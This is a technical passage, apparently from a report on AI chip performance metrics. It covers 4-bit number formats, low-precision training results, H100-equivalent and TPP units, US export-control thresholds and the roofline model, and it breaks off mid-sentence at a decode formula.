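| 2.4 | 2 | 2.5 | 1 | 2 |
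| −1.2 | −1 | −1.25 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

NVFP4 is off by 4% on the two middle values and MXFP4 by 17%. Both lose the smallest value.

A single outlier can do much more damage. If the 7.5 were 60, the NVFP4 scale would be 10, and the other three values would all round to zero. NVIDIA warns developers that this can happen when the largest value alone sets the scale. Smaller blocks limit the damage, since an outlier affects 15 neighbours in NVFP4 and 31 in MXFP4. They also require more scales, so NVFP4 takes 4.5 bits per number, including scales, while MXFP4 takes 4.25.

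Blackwell runs both formats at the same peak speed, so a datasheet gives no hint that one is more accurate.

### NVIDIA's 1,000-times chart

At the Computex trade show in June 2024, Jensen Huang presented a chart showing a 1,000-fold gain in AI performance per GPU over eight years. The chart's figures also appear in a slide deck by Wright (2024), *NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture, Powering the AI Factory*. The table below compares them with dense 16-bit figures, all in trillions of operations per second.

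| Generation | Chart figure | Format | Dense 16-bit | Gain on chart | Gain in dense 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal, 2016 | 19 | FP16 | 19 | – | – |
| Volta | 130 | FP16 | 130 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Ampere | 620 | FP16, sparse | 312 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Hopper | 4,000 | FP8, sparse | 989 | 6.5 | 3.2 |
| Blackwell, 2024 | 20,000 | FP4, sparse | 2,500 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| Whole period | | | | 1,053 | 132 |

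The chart labels the format changes but not the switch to sparse figures. The Next Platform's *Nvidia Unfolds GPU, Interconnect Roadmaps Out To 2027* (2024) calculated the exact ratio, 1,053, and divided it by four to adjust for the format, leaving 263. That result still includes Blackwell's gain from sparsity. The chart's 20,000 trillion operations per second must be a sparse figure, because the GB200's dense 4-bit peak is about 10,000 trillion.

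The remaining 132-fold gain comes partly from more multiply-adds per SM and partly from more SMs. In a set of lecture slides, NVIDIA gives Pascal's P100 64 general-purpose units per SM and an FP16 rate twice the FP32 rate, so each SM does 128 FP16 multiply-adds per cycle. A Blackwell SM does 4,096, or 32 times as many. The P100 has 56 SMs on one die, while Blackwell has 74 on each of its two dies.

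| Source of the gain | Factor | Gain still unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 to FP4 | 4 | 263 |
| Sparsity | 2 | 132 |
| Two dies in place of one | 2 | 66 |
| Matrix units in each SM | 32 | 2.06 |
| More SMs per die | 1.32 | 1.56 |
| Higher clock speed | 1.56 | 1 |

The clock factor compares Blackwell's 2,062 MHz with about 1,325 MHz for the P100. The P100 speed is inferred from its figure of 19 trillion operations per second, and it matches the speed of the plug-in card. NVIDIA rated the faster P100 module at about 21 trillion, and using that figure would lower the total gain to about 940-fold.

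Without the gains from format, sparsity and matrix units, the improvement is about 4.1-fold. This fits Epoch AI's estimate that raw operations per second have grown by about 20% a year, with tensor cores and narrower formats adding to that. Growth of 20% a year for eight years gives a 4.3-fold increase.

Not all of these factors are likely to repeat. Sparsity was a one-time doubling. The number format can halve in width only twice more before reaching a single bit. The factor of 32 combines a fourfold gain from the introduction of tensor cores in Volta, which raised multiply-adds per SM from 128 to 512, with a doubling in each of the next three generations. That doubling could continue, but it takes up silicon. Extrapolating the chart implies a doubling time of 9.6 months, compared with 13.6 months for the dense 16-bit figures.

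### Three rules for comparing chips

An analyst can compare chips at one fixed format, compare each at its best format, or compare them at the formats developers used at the time. The choice changes the gain from the A100 to the GB300 by a factor of six:

| Rule | A100 | H100 | GB300 | A100 to H100 | H100 to GB300 | A100 to GB300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed format, 16-bit | 312 | 989 | 2,500 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 8 |
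| Best floating-point format | 312 | 1,979 | 15,000 | 6.3 | 7.6 | 48 |
| Best format, integers included | 1,248 | 1,979 | 15,000 | 1.6 | 7.6 | 12 |
| Format in use for training | 312 (BF16) | 989 (BF16) | 5,000 (FP8) | 3.2 | 5.1 | 16 |

Comparing chips in a fixed format isolates improvements in the hardware, needs no judgement about what developers do, and works for chips going back to Pascal. The drawback is that chipmakers eventually stop devoting chip area to older formats. From the GB200 to the GB300, dense 16-bit speed stayed at about 2,500 trillion operations per second while 4-bit speed rose by half, so a 16-bit comparison shows no progress.

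Using each chip's best format gives credit for that kind of specialisation and sets an upper limit on what a buyer could gain. But it treats 4-bit and 16-bit operations as equally useful. It's also sensitive to formats that hardly anyone trains in. For example, counting the A100's 4-bit integer format cuts its lag behind the GB300 from 48-fold to 12-fold.

Rating each chip by the number format its owner uses comes closest to the performance an AI company gets from its chips. The main weakness of this method is that companies often don't disclose their formats. A chip's rating can also change after its release. An H100 that trained a model in BF16 in 2023 counts as 989 TFLOP/s, and the same H100 counts as 1,979 TFLOP/s once its owner switches to FP8.

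A fixed number format seems best for tracking trends in chip design, as long as the analyst switches to a narrower format when chipmakers abandon the old one. H100-equivalents, for example, compare chips by their 8-bit throughput. A forecast of how much training or inference the world's chips can do needs to be based on the formats those workloads use. A chip's throughput in its fastest format is useful mainly as an upper bound.

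### Can a narrow format carry training?

Narrow formats are harder to use for training than for inference, because rounding errors feed into every weight update over trillions of tokens. The usual test is to train the same model once in the narrow format and once in a wider one, then compare the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text.

The Chinese company DeepSeek showed that 8 bits can be enough for large-scale training when it trained DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, largely in FP8. In smaller test runs, the loss with FP8 stayed within 0.25% of the loss with BF16. In September 2025, NVIDIA described FP8 training as widely adopted and used it as the baseline for its first large 4-bit run.

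The later 4-bit results in the table below come from four sources. Two are NVIDIA's reports on its own models, *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). The other two, *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) and *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026), study training methods. "Active" parameters are those a model uses for any one token.

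| Source | Format | Parameters | Tokens | Loss above the wider format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | FP8 | 671 billion, 37 active | 14.8 trillion | Under 0.25% (smaller tests) |
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | NVFP4 | 12 billion | 10 trillion | Under 1%, then about 1.5% (against FP8) |
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | MXFP4 | 8 billion | 1 trillion | About 2.5% |
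| *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* | NVFP4 | 8 billion | 160 billion | 0.87% to 2.88% |
| Agrusa and colleagues | NVFP4 | 8 billion | 1 trillion | Under 1.2% |
| Agrusa and colleagues | NVFP4 | 30 billion, 3 active | 1 trillion | Under 0.81% |
| *Nemotron 3 Super* | NVFP4 | 120 billion, 12 active | 25 trillion | – |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | NVFP4 | 550 billion, 55 active | 20 trillion | Under 0.4% on average |

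The gaps are small and mostly don't lower task scores. The 12-billion-parameter model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, against 62.62% for the same model trained in FP8. It did worse at coding, averaging 56.7% against 59.5%, though NVIDIA suspects this difference is noise. For Nemotron 3 Super, NVIDIA tried switching the run to 8-bit numbers after 19 trillion tokens. The loss improved but the task scores did not, so the company kept 4-bit training to the end.

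Training in 4-bit precision requires extra techniques as well as 4-bit circuits. NVIDIA rounds gradients (the signals that tell each weight how to change) at random, with the odds set so that the errors cancel on average. A gradient of 2.4 becomes 2 with 60% probability and 3 with 40%. NVIDIA also uses the random Hadamard transform, which mixes neighbouring numbers so that an outlier spreads across its group. For example, it can turn 8, 0, 0, 0 into 4, 4, 4, 4, though some of the 4s may be negative. Later arithmetic undoes the mixing.

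NVIDIA also leaves some layers in a wider format. When Agrusa and colleagues put every layer of their 8-billion-parameter model into 4 bits, training broke down after about 300 billion tokens, even with their improved method. Keeping the last 15% of the network in BF16 prevented this. The mixture lowers the speedup. If a fraction *f* of the operations run *r* times as fast, the overall speedup is:

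$$\text{speedup} = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/r}$$

With 85% of the operations in 4 bits, the GB200's fourfold speedup over 16-bit arithmetic falls to 2.8 times, and the GB300's sixfold speedup falls to 3.4 times. Even these figures are too high, because NVIDIA also keeps attention and some other parts in wider formats. *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* (2026), a study of 4-bit training for Huawei's chips, put only about 75% of its model's active parameters in layers that ran in 4 bits. If the same share of operations runs in 4 bits, the GB300's speedup falls to 2.7 times. The study emulated 4-bit numbers on 16-bit hardware, so it could test accuracy but not speed.

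A developer can close a loss gap by training longer, but that takes more computing power. In NVIDIA's 8-billion-parameter comparison, the final loss was about 2.5% higher with MXFP4 than with BF16, and about 1.5% higher with NVFP4. MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to match NVFP4's loss, which would cancel much of the benefit of a faster format.

Researchers have begun to build this price into scaling laws, the formulas that predict loss from a model's size and training data. Agrusa and colleagues describe one such effort, Quartet, which links rounding error in the forward pass (computing the model's predictions) to less efficient use of parameters, and bias in the backward pass (computing the gradients) to less efficient use of data. In a standard scaling law, those penalties would enter like this:

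$$L = E + \frac{A}{(e_N N)^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(e_D D)^{\beta}}$$

Here *L* is the loss, *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of tokens, and *E*, *A*, *B*, *α* and *β* are constants fitted to data. The efficiencies *e*<sub>N</sub> and *e*<sub>D</sub> equal 1 for the wider format and are usually lower for a narrow one. The narrow format needs 1 ÷ (*e*<sub>N</sub> × *e*<sub>D</sub>) times as many operations to match the wider format's loss, so its real gain is the speedup multiplied by both efficiencies.

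As a rough illustration, suppose that closing each percentage point of the loss gap takes 36% more tokens. Closing a 1.5% gap would then take about 60% more tokens, cutting the GB200's 2.8-fold speedup to 1.7. Closing Nemotron 3 Ultra's 0.4% gap would take about 13% more, cutting the speedup to about 2.4. The 36% figure comes from a single small model, and extra tokens probably improve the loss less in longer runs. However, the task scores suggest that developers may not need to close the gap at all.

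The figure for Nemotron 3 Ultra probably understates the gap between the 4-bit model and one trained in BF16 from the start. NVIDIA took copies of the 4-bit model at three points in training, continued each in BF16 for 74 billion tokens, and measured how far the loss fell, instead of training a second 550-billion-parameter model in BF16. The run also became unstable twice. NVIDIA traced the first failure to a switch from 32 to 16 bits when adding up gradients for the output layer, which is unrelated to FP4. It never found the cause of the second, but switching everything to BF16 did not fix it, so 4-bit arithmetic was probably not the immediate problem.

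Small, short tests do not reliably predict the results of long runs. Agrusa and colleagues found that the ranking of their methods kept changing until well past 150 billion tokens, and that weaker methods often looked better at first. This weakens the evidence from *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, whose runs stopped at 160 billion tokens and whose final comparison uses the loss on a single batch.

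Nemotron 3 Ultra, the largest 4-bit run in the table, took about 6.6 × 10²⁴ operations, counting the usual six per active parameter per token. That is twice as many as DeepSeek-V3 but still fewer than the biggest training runs. NVIDIA estimated in 2025 that training a frontier model takes tens to hundreds of yottaFLOP, which is 10²⁵ operations or more. NVIDIA, which sells the chips that benefit from 4-bit training, lists OpenAI, Mistral and Kimi AI among the organisations helping to validate and refine the method. This shows interest, but not that any of them has trained a major model this way.

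### Inference is further along

Inference can use lower precision than training because the weights are fixed, so rounding errors can't build up over successive updates. Developers can train a model in 16 bits, convert it to 4 bits and check the result before release. Tirumala and Wong report that a 340-billion-parameter NVIDIA model scored 81.1 on MMLU, a knowledge test, in both BF16 and FP4.

Results vary more on harder tests. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) compares BF16 and NVFP4 versions of the same model on ten benchmarks, most of which involve multi-step tool use. NVFP4 did worse on five, better on three and the same on two, with an average loss of 0.1 percentage points. The largest drop was from 24.4% to 22.1% on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line tasks. The model used similar numbers of tokens in both formats, so longer answers didn't cancel out the speedup.

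A "4-bit model" doesn't always use 4-bit arithmetic, however. When NVIDIA measured the speed of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, it used 4-bit weights but 8-bit activations, the numbers that pass between layers. Such a model needs less memory and bandwidth, but its multiplications generally run at the 8-bit rate. For prefill, an analyst should count the 4-bit peak only if both the weights and the activations have 4 bits. For decode, where reading the weights is often the bottleneck, 4-bit weights help even if the activations have 8 bits.

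### From silicon to use

NVIDIA introduced 4-bit floating-point circuits with Blackwell in 2024, published its first multi-trillion-token training run in September 2025 and reported its first 4-bit model with more than 100 billion parameters in 2026. Developers need time to obtain the chips, write the software and find a training method they trust with an expensive run.

According to Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025), the earlier formats FP16 and BF16 were each used in half of newly trained models by about the third year and became the default within five. If FP8 followed the same pattern, it would become standard around 2028. Epoch AI used a language model to extract formats from technical reports and code, and found 8 errors in the 194 labels it checked by hand. Missing data is a bigger problem, because Epoch AI could identify the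 format for only 272 of 837 notable models, and the developers of many recent high-profile models disclose too little.

A forecaster can turn this pattern into an S-shaped curve for the share of training work that has moved to a new format:

$$s(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1.1(t-3)}}$$

The share is 10% one year after adoption begins, 25% after two years, 50% after three, 75% after four and 90% after five. Dividing each format's share of operations by its speed, adding the results and taking the inverse gives a chip's average rate. Averaging the speeds directly, weighted by share, would be right only if the shares measured chip time.

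This example uses a GB300 and assumes that adoption of FP8 began in 2024 and of 4-bit training in 2026. For 4-bit training, it uses 8,570 trillion operations per second instead of the 15,000 peak because 15% of operations stay in BF16.

| Year | BF16 | FP8 | 4-bit | Average rate (trillion FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 75% | 21% | 4% | 2,900 |
| 2028 | 25% | 50% | 25% | 4,400 |
| 2030 | 4% | 21% | 75% | 6,900 |

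An instant switch to 4 bits would credit the chip with 15,000 from the day it shipped, about five times the 2026 figure.

The starting dates are guesses, and the curve may rise too slowly for the companies that own the most chips. Epoch AI gives large and small models equal weight, but found that early adopters tend to be among the largest users of computing power. That may be why NVIDIA could call FP8 widely adopted in 2025, when adoption on the curve is below 25%. Starting both transitions a year earlier raises the 2026 rate from 2,900 to 3,400.

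## Converting every chip to one unit

The cleaned table gives up to three throughput figures for each chip, but adding up the throughput of a data centre with several kinds of GPU, or drawing a single trend line, requires one figure per chip. Four units are in use for this. The choice of unit hardly matters for NVIDIA's chips from the A100 to the GB200, but the resulting figures differ by 50% or more for the GB300, Rubin and AMD's latest chips.

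### Four units

Write $P_b$ for a chip's dense peak in a format with $b$ bits, in trillions of operations per second. The units are then:

$$\text{H100e (8-bit)} = \frac{P_8}{1{,}979} \qquad\qquad \text{H100e (16-bit)} = \frac{P_{16}}{989}$$

$$\text{ML OP/s} = \max_{b \ge 8} P_b \qquad\qquad \text{TPP} = \max_b \,(b \times P_b)$$

An H100-equivalent (H100e) expresses a chip's performance as a number of H100s. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of estimated shipments, calculates this from 8-bit operations per second, in either FP8 or INT8. Google's TPUv7 does about 2.3 times as many of these as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e. Calculating H100e from 16-bit operations suits an owner who still trains in BF16.

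The ML OP/s column in Epoch AI's hardware dataset lists each chip's highest peak performance, in operations per second, across number formats of 8 bits or more. For the A100, this is 624 trillion, its INT8 peak.

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the number format, using whichever format gives the highest result. A chip that does 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second has a TPP of 4,800, and so does one that does 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second.

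Epoch AI prefers a reference chip because a number of H100s means more to most people than a number of operations. It picked the H100 because that was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. It picked 8 bits because it believes developers now use 8-bit formats widely for inference and major AI labs use them for training. The evidence on training is weaker, since in December 2025 IFP described 8-bit training as still in early adoption, with most models trained in 16-bit formats.

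Epoch AI also argues that the choice of number format rarely matters, because a chip's peak speed usually rises in proportion as the numbers use fewer bits. It considers operations per second the most useful single measure of a chip, but calls it "an imperfect proxy based on specifications on paper".

### The same chips in every unit

The table below applies the formulas to eight chips. Most inputs come from the cleaned table. IFP gives about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second for a server with eight V100s, which is about 125 trillion per chip. The H20 is a version of the H100 that NVIDIA slowed down for sale in China.

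| Chip | ML OP/s (trillions) | H100e, 8-bit | H100e, 16-bit | TPP | TPP relative to H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 125 | none | 0.13 | 2,000 | 0.13 |
| A100 | 624 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 4,992 | 0.32 |
| H20 | 296 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 2,368 | 0.15 |
| H100 | 1,979 | 1 | 1 | 15,832 | 1 |
| GB200 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 40,000 | 2.5 |
| GB300 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 60,000 | 3.8 |
| AMD MI355X | 5,033 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 60,400 | 3.8 |
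| Rubin | 17,500 | 8.8 | 4.0 | 140,000 | 8.8 |

In the rows where the last column matches both H100e columns, halving the bits doubles the speed, so peak times bit width is a constant, $C$. The bit width then cancels out of the ratio between two chips:

$$\frac{P_b}{P_b^{\text{H100}}} = \frac{C/b}{C^{\text{H100}}/b} = \frac{C}{C^{\text{H100}}}$$

Any format gives the same answer, and so does TPP. The A100 comes out at 0.32 H100s however an analyst does the sum.

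The GB300 is an exception because its TPP varies with precision. It is 40,000 in both 16-bit (2,500 × 16) and 8-bit arithmetic (5,000 × 8), but 60,000 in 4-bit (15,000 × 4), and the formula uses the highest value. A fleet of 100,000 GB300s equals about 253,000 H100e by 8-bit throughput and 379,000 by TPP. The standalone B300 has the same gap. IFP lists a B300 server with eight GPUs at 108 PFLOPS in FP4 and 36 in FP8, or 13.5 and 4.5 per GPU. The FP4 figure gives a TPP of 54,000.

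Under TPP, a 4-bit operation counts as half an 8-bit one, which makes a GB300 equivalent to 3.8 H100s. That ratio is too high for a lab whose models don't work in 4 bits. The lab can't use the extra 4-bit speed, so a GB300 is equivalent to only 2.5 H100s. The ratio is too low for a lab that loses nothing by switching from 8 bits to 4, because each 4-bit operation is as useful to it as an 8-bit one and a GB300 is equivalent to 7.6 H100s.

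IFP also objects that TPP gives misleading comparisons between chip generations because it treats operations in different formats as directly comparable. The choice of measure also changes IFP's estimate of the US lead over China. Assuming no chip exports to China and no smuggling, IFP expects the United States to gain 21 times as much computing power as China from chips made in 2026 if it counts Blackwell in FP8, and 49 times as much if it counts Blackwell in FP4. Its earlier estimate, which used TPP, was 31 times as much.

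A 6-bit format inflates the TPP of AMD's MI355X. AMD runs FP6 at the same speed as FP4, about 10,066 trillion operations per second, while NVIDIA runs it at the speed of FP8. Multiplying AMD's speed by 6 bits gives a TPP of 60,400, compared with 40,300 for the chip's 4-, 8- and 16-bit formats. The MI355X's TPP is therefore 50% higher than the GB200's because of a format that the chip's owner may never use. An analyst who calculates TPP from only the 4-, 8- and 16-bit columns of a spec table will miss the higher figure.

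For Rubin, TPP and 8-bit throughput give similar H100 equivalents (H100e), but 16-bit throughput gives a much lower one. Rubin's 8-bit rate is 3.5 times the GB300's, while its 16-bit rate is only 1.6 times as high. A lab that trains in BF16 would get the work of about four H100s from a Rubin GPU, less than half its 8-bit H100e.

The choice of unit affects trend lines as well as single comparisons. Performance in 8-bit H100e stays flat from the GB200 to the GB300, then rises 3.5-fold from the GB300 to Rubin. TPP rises 1.5-fold in the first step and 2.3-fold in the second. The total increase is the same, but an analyst whose data stop at the GB300 would fit different slopes to the two measures.

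The V100's tensor cores accept only 16-bit inputs, so there is no 8-bit tensor figure from which to calculate its 8-bit H100e. One solution is to assume that 8-bit work runs at the 16-bit rate, which gives 125 ÷ 1,979, or 0.06 H100s. ML OP/s does this automatically, since it uses the best format of 8 bits *or wider*. TPP gives 0.13 because it gives more weight to operations on wider numbers. The higher figure is fair for a job that needs 16 bits, and the lower one for a job that doesn't. From the V100 to the A100, ML OP/s rises fivefold and the 16-bit peak rises 2.5-fold. The remaining factor of two comes from the addition of 8-bit tensor arithmetic.

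8-bit H100e seems the best default for AI work, mainly because it doesn't count 4-bit speed, which developers are only starting to use in training. It helps to keep each chip's peak speeds in separate columns and convert them at the last step, because an analyst who has stored only the H100e can't recalculate it when the common format changes.

### TPP in US export law

Export officials have wanted a single number for computer performance for decades. Until 2006, the United States rated computers by "composite theoretical performance", in millions of theoretical operations per second. That year, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security replaced this measure with "adjusted peak performance", in weighted trillions of floating-point operations per second (*Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance*, 2006). The bureau now rates AI chips by total processing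 performance (TPP).

The legal definition is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023):

$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{MacTOPS} \times \text{bit length}$$

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-adds per second, in trillions. The 2 in the TPP formula converts multiply-adds to operations. A datasheet's TFLOPS figure already includes this factor, so doubling the H100's 989 TFLOPS again gives a TPP of about 31,600 instead of the correct 15,800.

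The technical notes resolve most of the ambiguities that make datasheets hard to compare. The dense figure counts if a chip handles both sparse and dense matrices, and the highest figure counts if formats give different results. The bit length is that of the longer input, so multiplying a 4-bit weight by an 8-bit activation is an 8-bit operation. The rule adds up the performance of all the processing units on a chip, so a designer can't stay under a limit by splitting the arithmetic among several small processors. It treats the highest rate the maker advertises as the peak.

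The dense rule means using Rubin's 35 PFLOPS rating, which gives a TPP of 140,000. The sparse rating of 50 PFLOPS would give 200,000.

If the rule limited only TPP, a maker could get around it by selling smaller chips of the same design, each under the limit, and customers could buy more of them. The rule therefore also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by die area in square millimetres. Only logic dies with non-planar transistors, the kind in advanced chips, count towards the area, so adding cheap silicon from an older process to a package doesn't lower its density.

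The 2023 text puts a data-centre chip under control if it meets any row of this table. The codes are paragraphs of the US control list:

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

A chip that its maker neither designs nor markets for data centres escapes the entry unless its TPP is 4,800 or more.

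The A100 has a TPP of 4,992 and a die of 826 mm², so its density is 6.04, and it slightly exceeds both limits in 3A090.a. The density limit of 5.92 equals the density of a chip with a TPP of 4,800 and a die of 811 mm², almost the size of the H100's. The density limit extends the 4,800 limit to smaller chips with equally dense arithmetic.

There are several TPP thresholds, so how far a chip exceeds the limit depends on which one is used. IFP says the H100 and H200 exceed the thresholds by almost ten times, which is true of the lowest one, 1,600. Their TPP is 3.3 times the 4,800 threshold.

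These thresholds date from 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) has since amended the entry, so anyone classifying a chip needs the current wording.

### The H20

NVIDIA designed the H20 to comply with these thresholds. Its 8-bit peak is 296 trillion operations per second, which gives a TPP of 2,368, about 1% below the 2,400 threshold. If its die is 814 mm², the same as the H100's, its density is 2.9, below the 3.2 threshold that would have restricted it even with a TPP under 2,400. A large die with most of its arithmetic disabled has a low density because the disabled area still counts toward die size.

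The 2023 thresholds don't mention memory, and NVIDIA left the memory strong:

| | H20 | H100 SXM | H20 relative to H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 2,368 | 15,832 | 0.15 |
| Memory (GB) | 96 | 80 | 1.2 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 4.0 | 3.35 | 1.2 |
| NVLink, both directions (GB/s) | 900 | 900 | 1.0 |

An H20 would take nearly seven times as long as an H100 to do prefill, but it could be about 20% faster at decode with a single user. IFP calls the H20 highly competitive on price and performance for some inference work.

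IFP estimates that about 1.46 million H20s and 3.56 million other Hopper chips were in place worldwide by the end of 2025. The H20s made up 29% of these chips but provided only 6% of the combined 8-bit throughput. They provided between 26% and 33% of the memory bandwidth, depending on how many of the other chips were H200s. H20s would therefore add little to a national total in H100e, though they could be running a large share of that country's chatbots.

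The H20 complied with the thresholds, but by December 2025 it needed a licence for export to China, according to IFP, and the US government had approved only limited quantities.

### The rules of 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) added memory bandwidth to the test. Since January 2026, the bureau has reviewed case by case applications to export chips from the United States to China or Macau if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its "total DRAM bandwidth" is below 6,500 GB/s. DRAM is the type of memory in the stacks beside a GPU's compute dies. Other applications for China still face a presumption of denial.

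Even for a chip within both limits, the exporter still needs a licence and must meet further conditions, such as showing that the sale won't delay orders from US customers. It must also have an independent US laboratory confirm the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth and interconnect bandwidth. The 2023 rule accepts the maker's advertised peak without this check.

The rule names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as chips that qualify. The H200 is well within the limits, with a TPP of 15,832 and memory bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. The MI325X is rated at 5.2 PFLOPS for sparse 8-bit operations, which is 2.6 PFLOPS dense and gives a TPP of about 20,800. Officials appear to have set the TPP limit just above that chip.

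The bandwidth limit makes no difference for any chip in the cleaned table, since each one with more than 6,500 GB/s also has a TPP well above 21,000. It affects chips that don't exist yet. Without it, NVIDIA could cut Rubin's TPP to 20,000, as it cut the H100's to make the H20, and keep 19,200 GB/s of bandwidth. The H20, at 4,000 GB/s, is under both limits.

Officials have also begun to use TPP to measure whole data centres. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips if the supplier knows they will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries. Data centres that share work over a network count as one.

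| Chip | Chips that make up 12 million TPP | Their 8-bit H100e |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 5,068 | 758 |
| H100 | 758 | 758 |
| GB200 | 300 | 758 |
| GB300 | 200 | 505 |
| Rubin | 86 | 758 |

An operator with GB300s reaches the limit with a third less 8-bit computing power than one with GB200s, even though its customers may be running 8-bit models that don't use the chip's extra 4-bit speed. An operator buying racks of 72 chips would cross the limit with its third GB300 rack or its second Rubin rack.

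### Whether a FLOP is the same work on every chip

The H20 shows that a count of operations is incomplete. In 2026, critics of single-number units went further and argued that operations on different chips are no longer comparable. When nearly every AI chip was a GPU or something close to one, errors in the unit were similar across chips and mostly cancelled out, but new designs differ more. The Korean company FuriosaAI builds its RNGD chip around tensor contraction, which combines arrays with several dimensions directly instead of first turning them into matrices. Each number the chip fetches then takes part in more arithmetic, so on this view its FLOP/s and a GPU's measure different kinds of work.

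An 8-bit multiply-add is the same arithmetic in a matrix multiplication as in a tensor contraction, so that example doesn't quite support the conclusion. The two operations may differ in how often the arithmetic units sit idle waiting for data. This is a good reason to distrust peak throughput as a measure of speed, and the remedy is to measure utilisation.

Other designs are harder to convert to H100e. Taalas hard-wires particular models into its chips, so they can't be used to train a different one, no matter how many operations they perform. Groq's LPU keeps data in on-chip memory and can move it at 150 TB/s, nearly eight times Rubin's bandwidth. An H100e figure would not reflect this bandwidth, which is the LPU's main strength.

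A more radical proposal is to count information instead of operations. It would score each operation by how far it narrows down the possible answers. Suppose a program uses 64-bit arithmetic on numbers that take only the sixteen values of FP4. TPP, which weights operations by bit width, scores each of its operations 16 times as high as those of a program that gets the same answers with 4-bit arithmetic. The information measure would score the two programs equally. But the result depends on the data as well as the chip, so a datasheet could give only an upper limit.

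The critics would replace the single unit with a separate growth model for each type of chip, tracking what holds it back in design, manufacturing and use. This could help forecasters spot a new type of chip before it becomes important. But they would still need a common unit to estimate how much computing power China has or how fast the world's stock is growing, because both require adding different types of chips together.

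For now, unusual chips probably cause little error in large totals. NVIDIA, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei supply the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI, and the critics expect GPU-style designs to dominate until about 2028. If unusual chips made up 5% of a total in H100e and each should count for three times its rating, the true total would be 10% higher. Uncertainty about how many chips exist matters more, since Epoch AI's 90% confidence intervals for chip sales mostly run from about a third below the central estimate to half above it.

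Regulators can't rely on errors averaging out, because a threshold applies to one chip at a time. For example, the January 2026 rule counts only DRAM bandwidth. Groq's LPU stores its data in SRAM, a different type of memory, so none of its 150 TB/s counts towards the 6.5 TB/s limit.

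## Adding memory and interconnect bandwidth

An H100-equivalent measures only arithmetic performance. To estimate how fast a chip will run a particular job, an analyst also needs to know how many bytes the job moves. The standard way to combine arithmetic and data movement is the roofline model, which Samuel Williams, Andrew Waterman and David Patterson published in 2009.

### The roofline model

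A chip can usually fetch the next numbers while it works on the current ones, so whichever takes longer sets the pace. If $P$ is peak throughput, $B$ is memory bandwidth and $I$ is the job's arithmetic intensity (operations per byte moved from memory), then:

$$\text{attainable throughput} = \min(P,\; B \times I)$$

Plotted against intensity, attainable performance slopes upwards and then goes flat, like a roof. The corner, called the ridge point, is at an intensity of $P \div B$. Memory bandwidth limits the chip below that intensity, and arithmetic limits it above.

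Each number format has its own peak, so each has its own ridge point. These come from the dense figures in the cleaned table:

| Chip | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Ridge point, 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 SXM, 80 GB | 2.04 | 153 | 306 (INT8) | 612 (INT4) |
| H20 | 4.0 | 37 | 74 | none |
| H100 SXM | 3.35 | 295 | 591 | none |
| GB300 | ≈8 | ≈313 | ≈625 | ≈1,875 |
| Rubin | 19.2 | 208 | 911 | 1,823 |

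On an 8-bit job that does 100 operations per byte, the H100 can reach 335 trillion operations per second and Rubin 1,920 trillion. Rubin is therefore 5.7 times as fast, which is the ratio of their bandwidths. At 2,000 operations per byte, both chips reach their peaks and Rubin is 8.8 times as fast.

A higher ridge point makes a chip's rated performance harder to reach, because software must perform more operations on each byte it moves. In 16-bit formats, the ridge point nearly doubled from the A100 to the H100, then stayed about level until it fell with Rubin. In 8-bit formats, it has risen with every generation shown here except the H20, which was deliberately slowed.

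Both inputs come from the chip's specifications, so the ridge point of a working chip is somewhat different. If heat and power limits held an H100 to 731 trillion 16-bit operations per second while its memory ran at full speed, its ridge point would be 218 instead of 295. Engineers mostly use the roofline model to judge software. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* treats a gap between the roofline and a measured result as a sign that the software needs more work.

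### Decode for a 70-billion-parameter model

Decode is where the roofline matters most, because a single user's token takes only one multiply-add for each weight the chip reads. If the chip serves a batch of $b$ users at once, it reads each weight once and uses it $b$ times. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, writes the time for one step, which gives every user one token, as:

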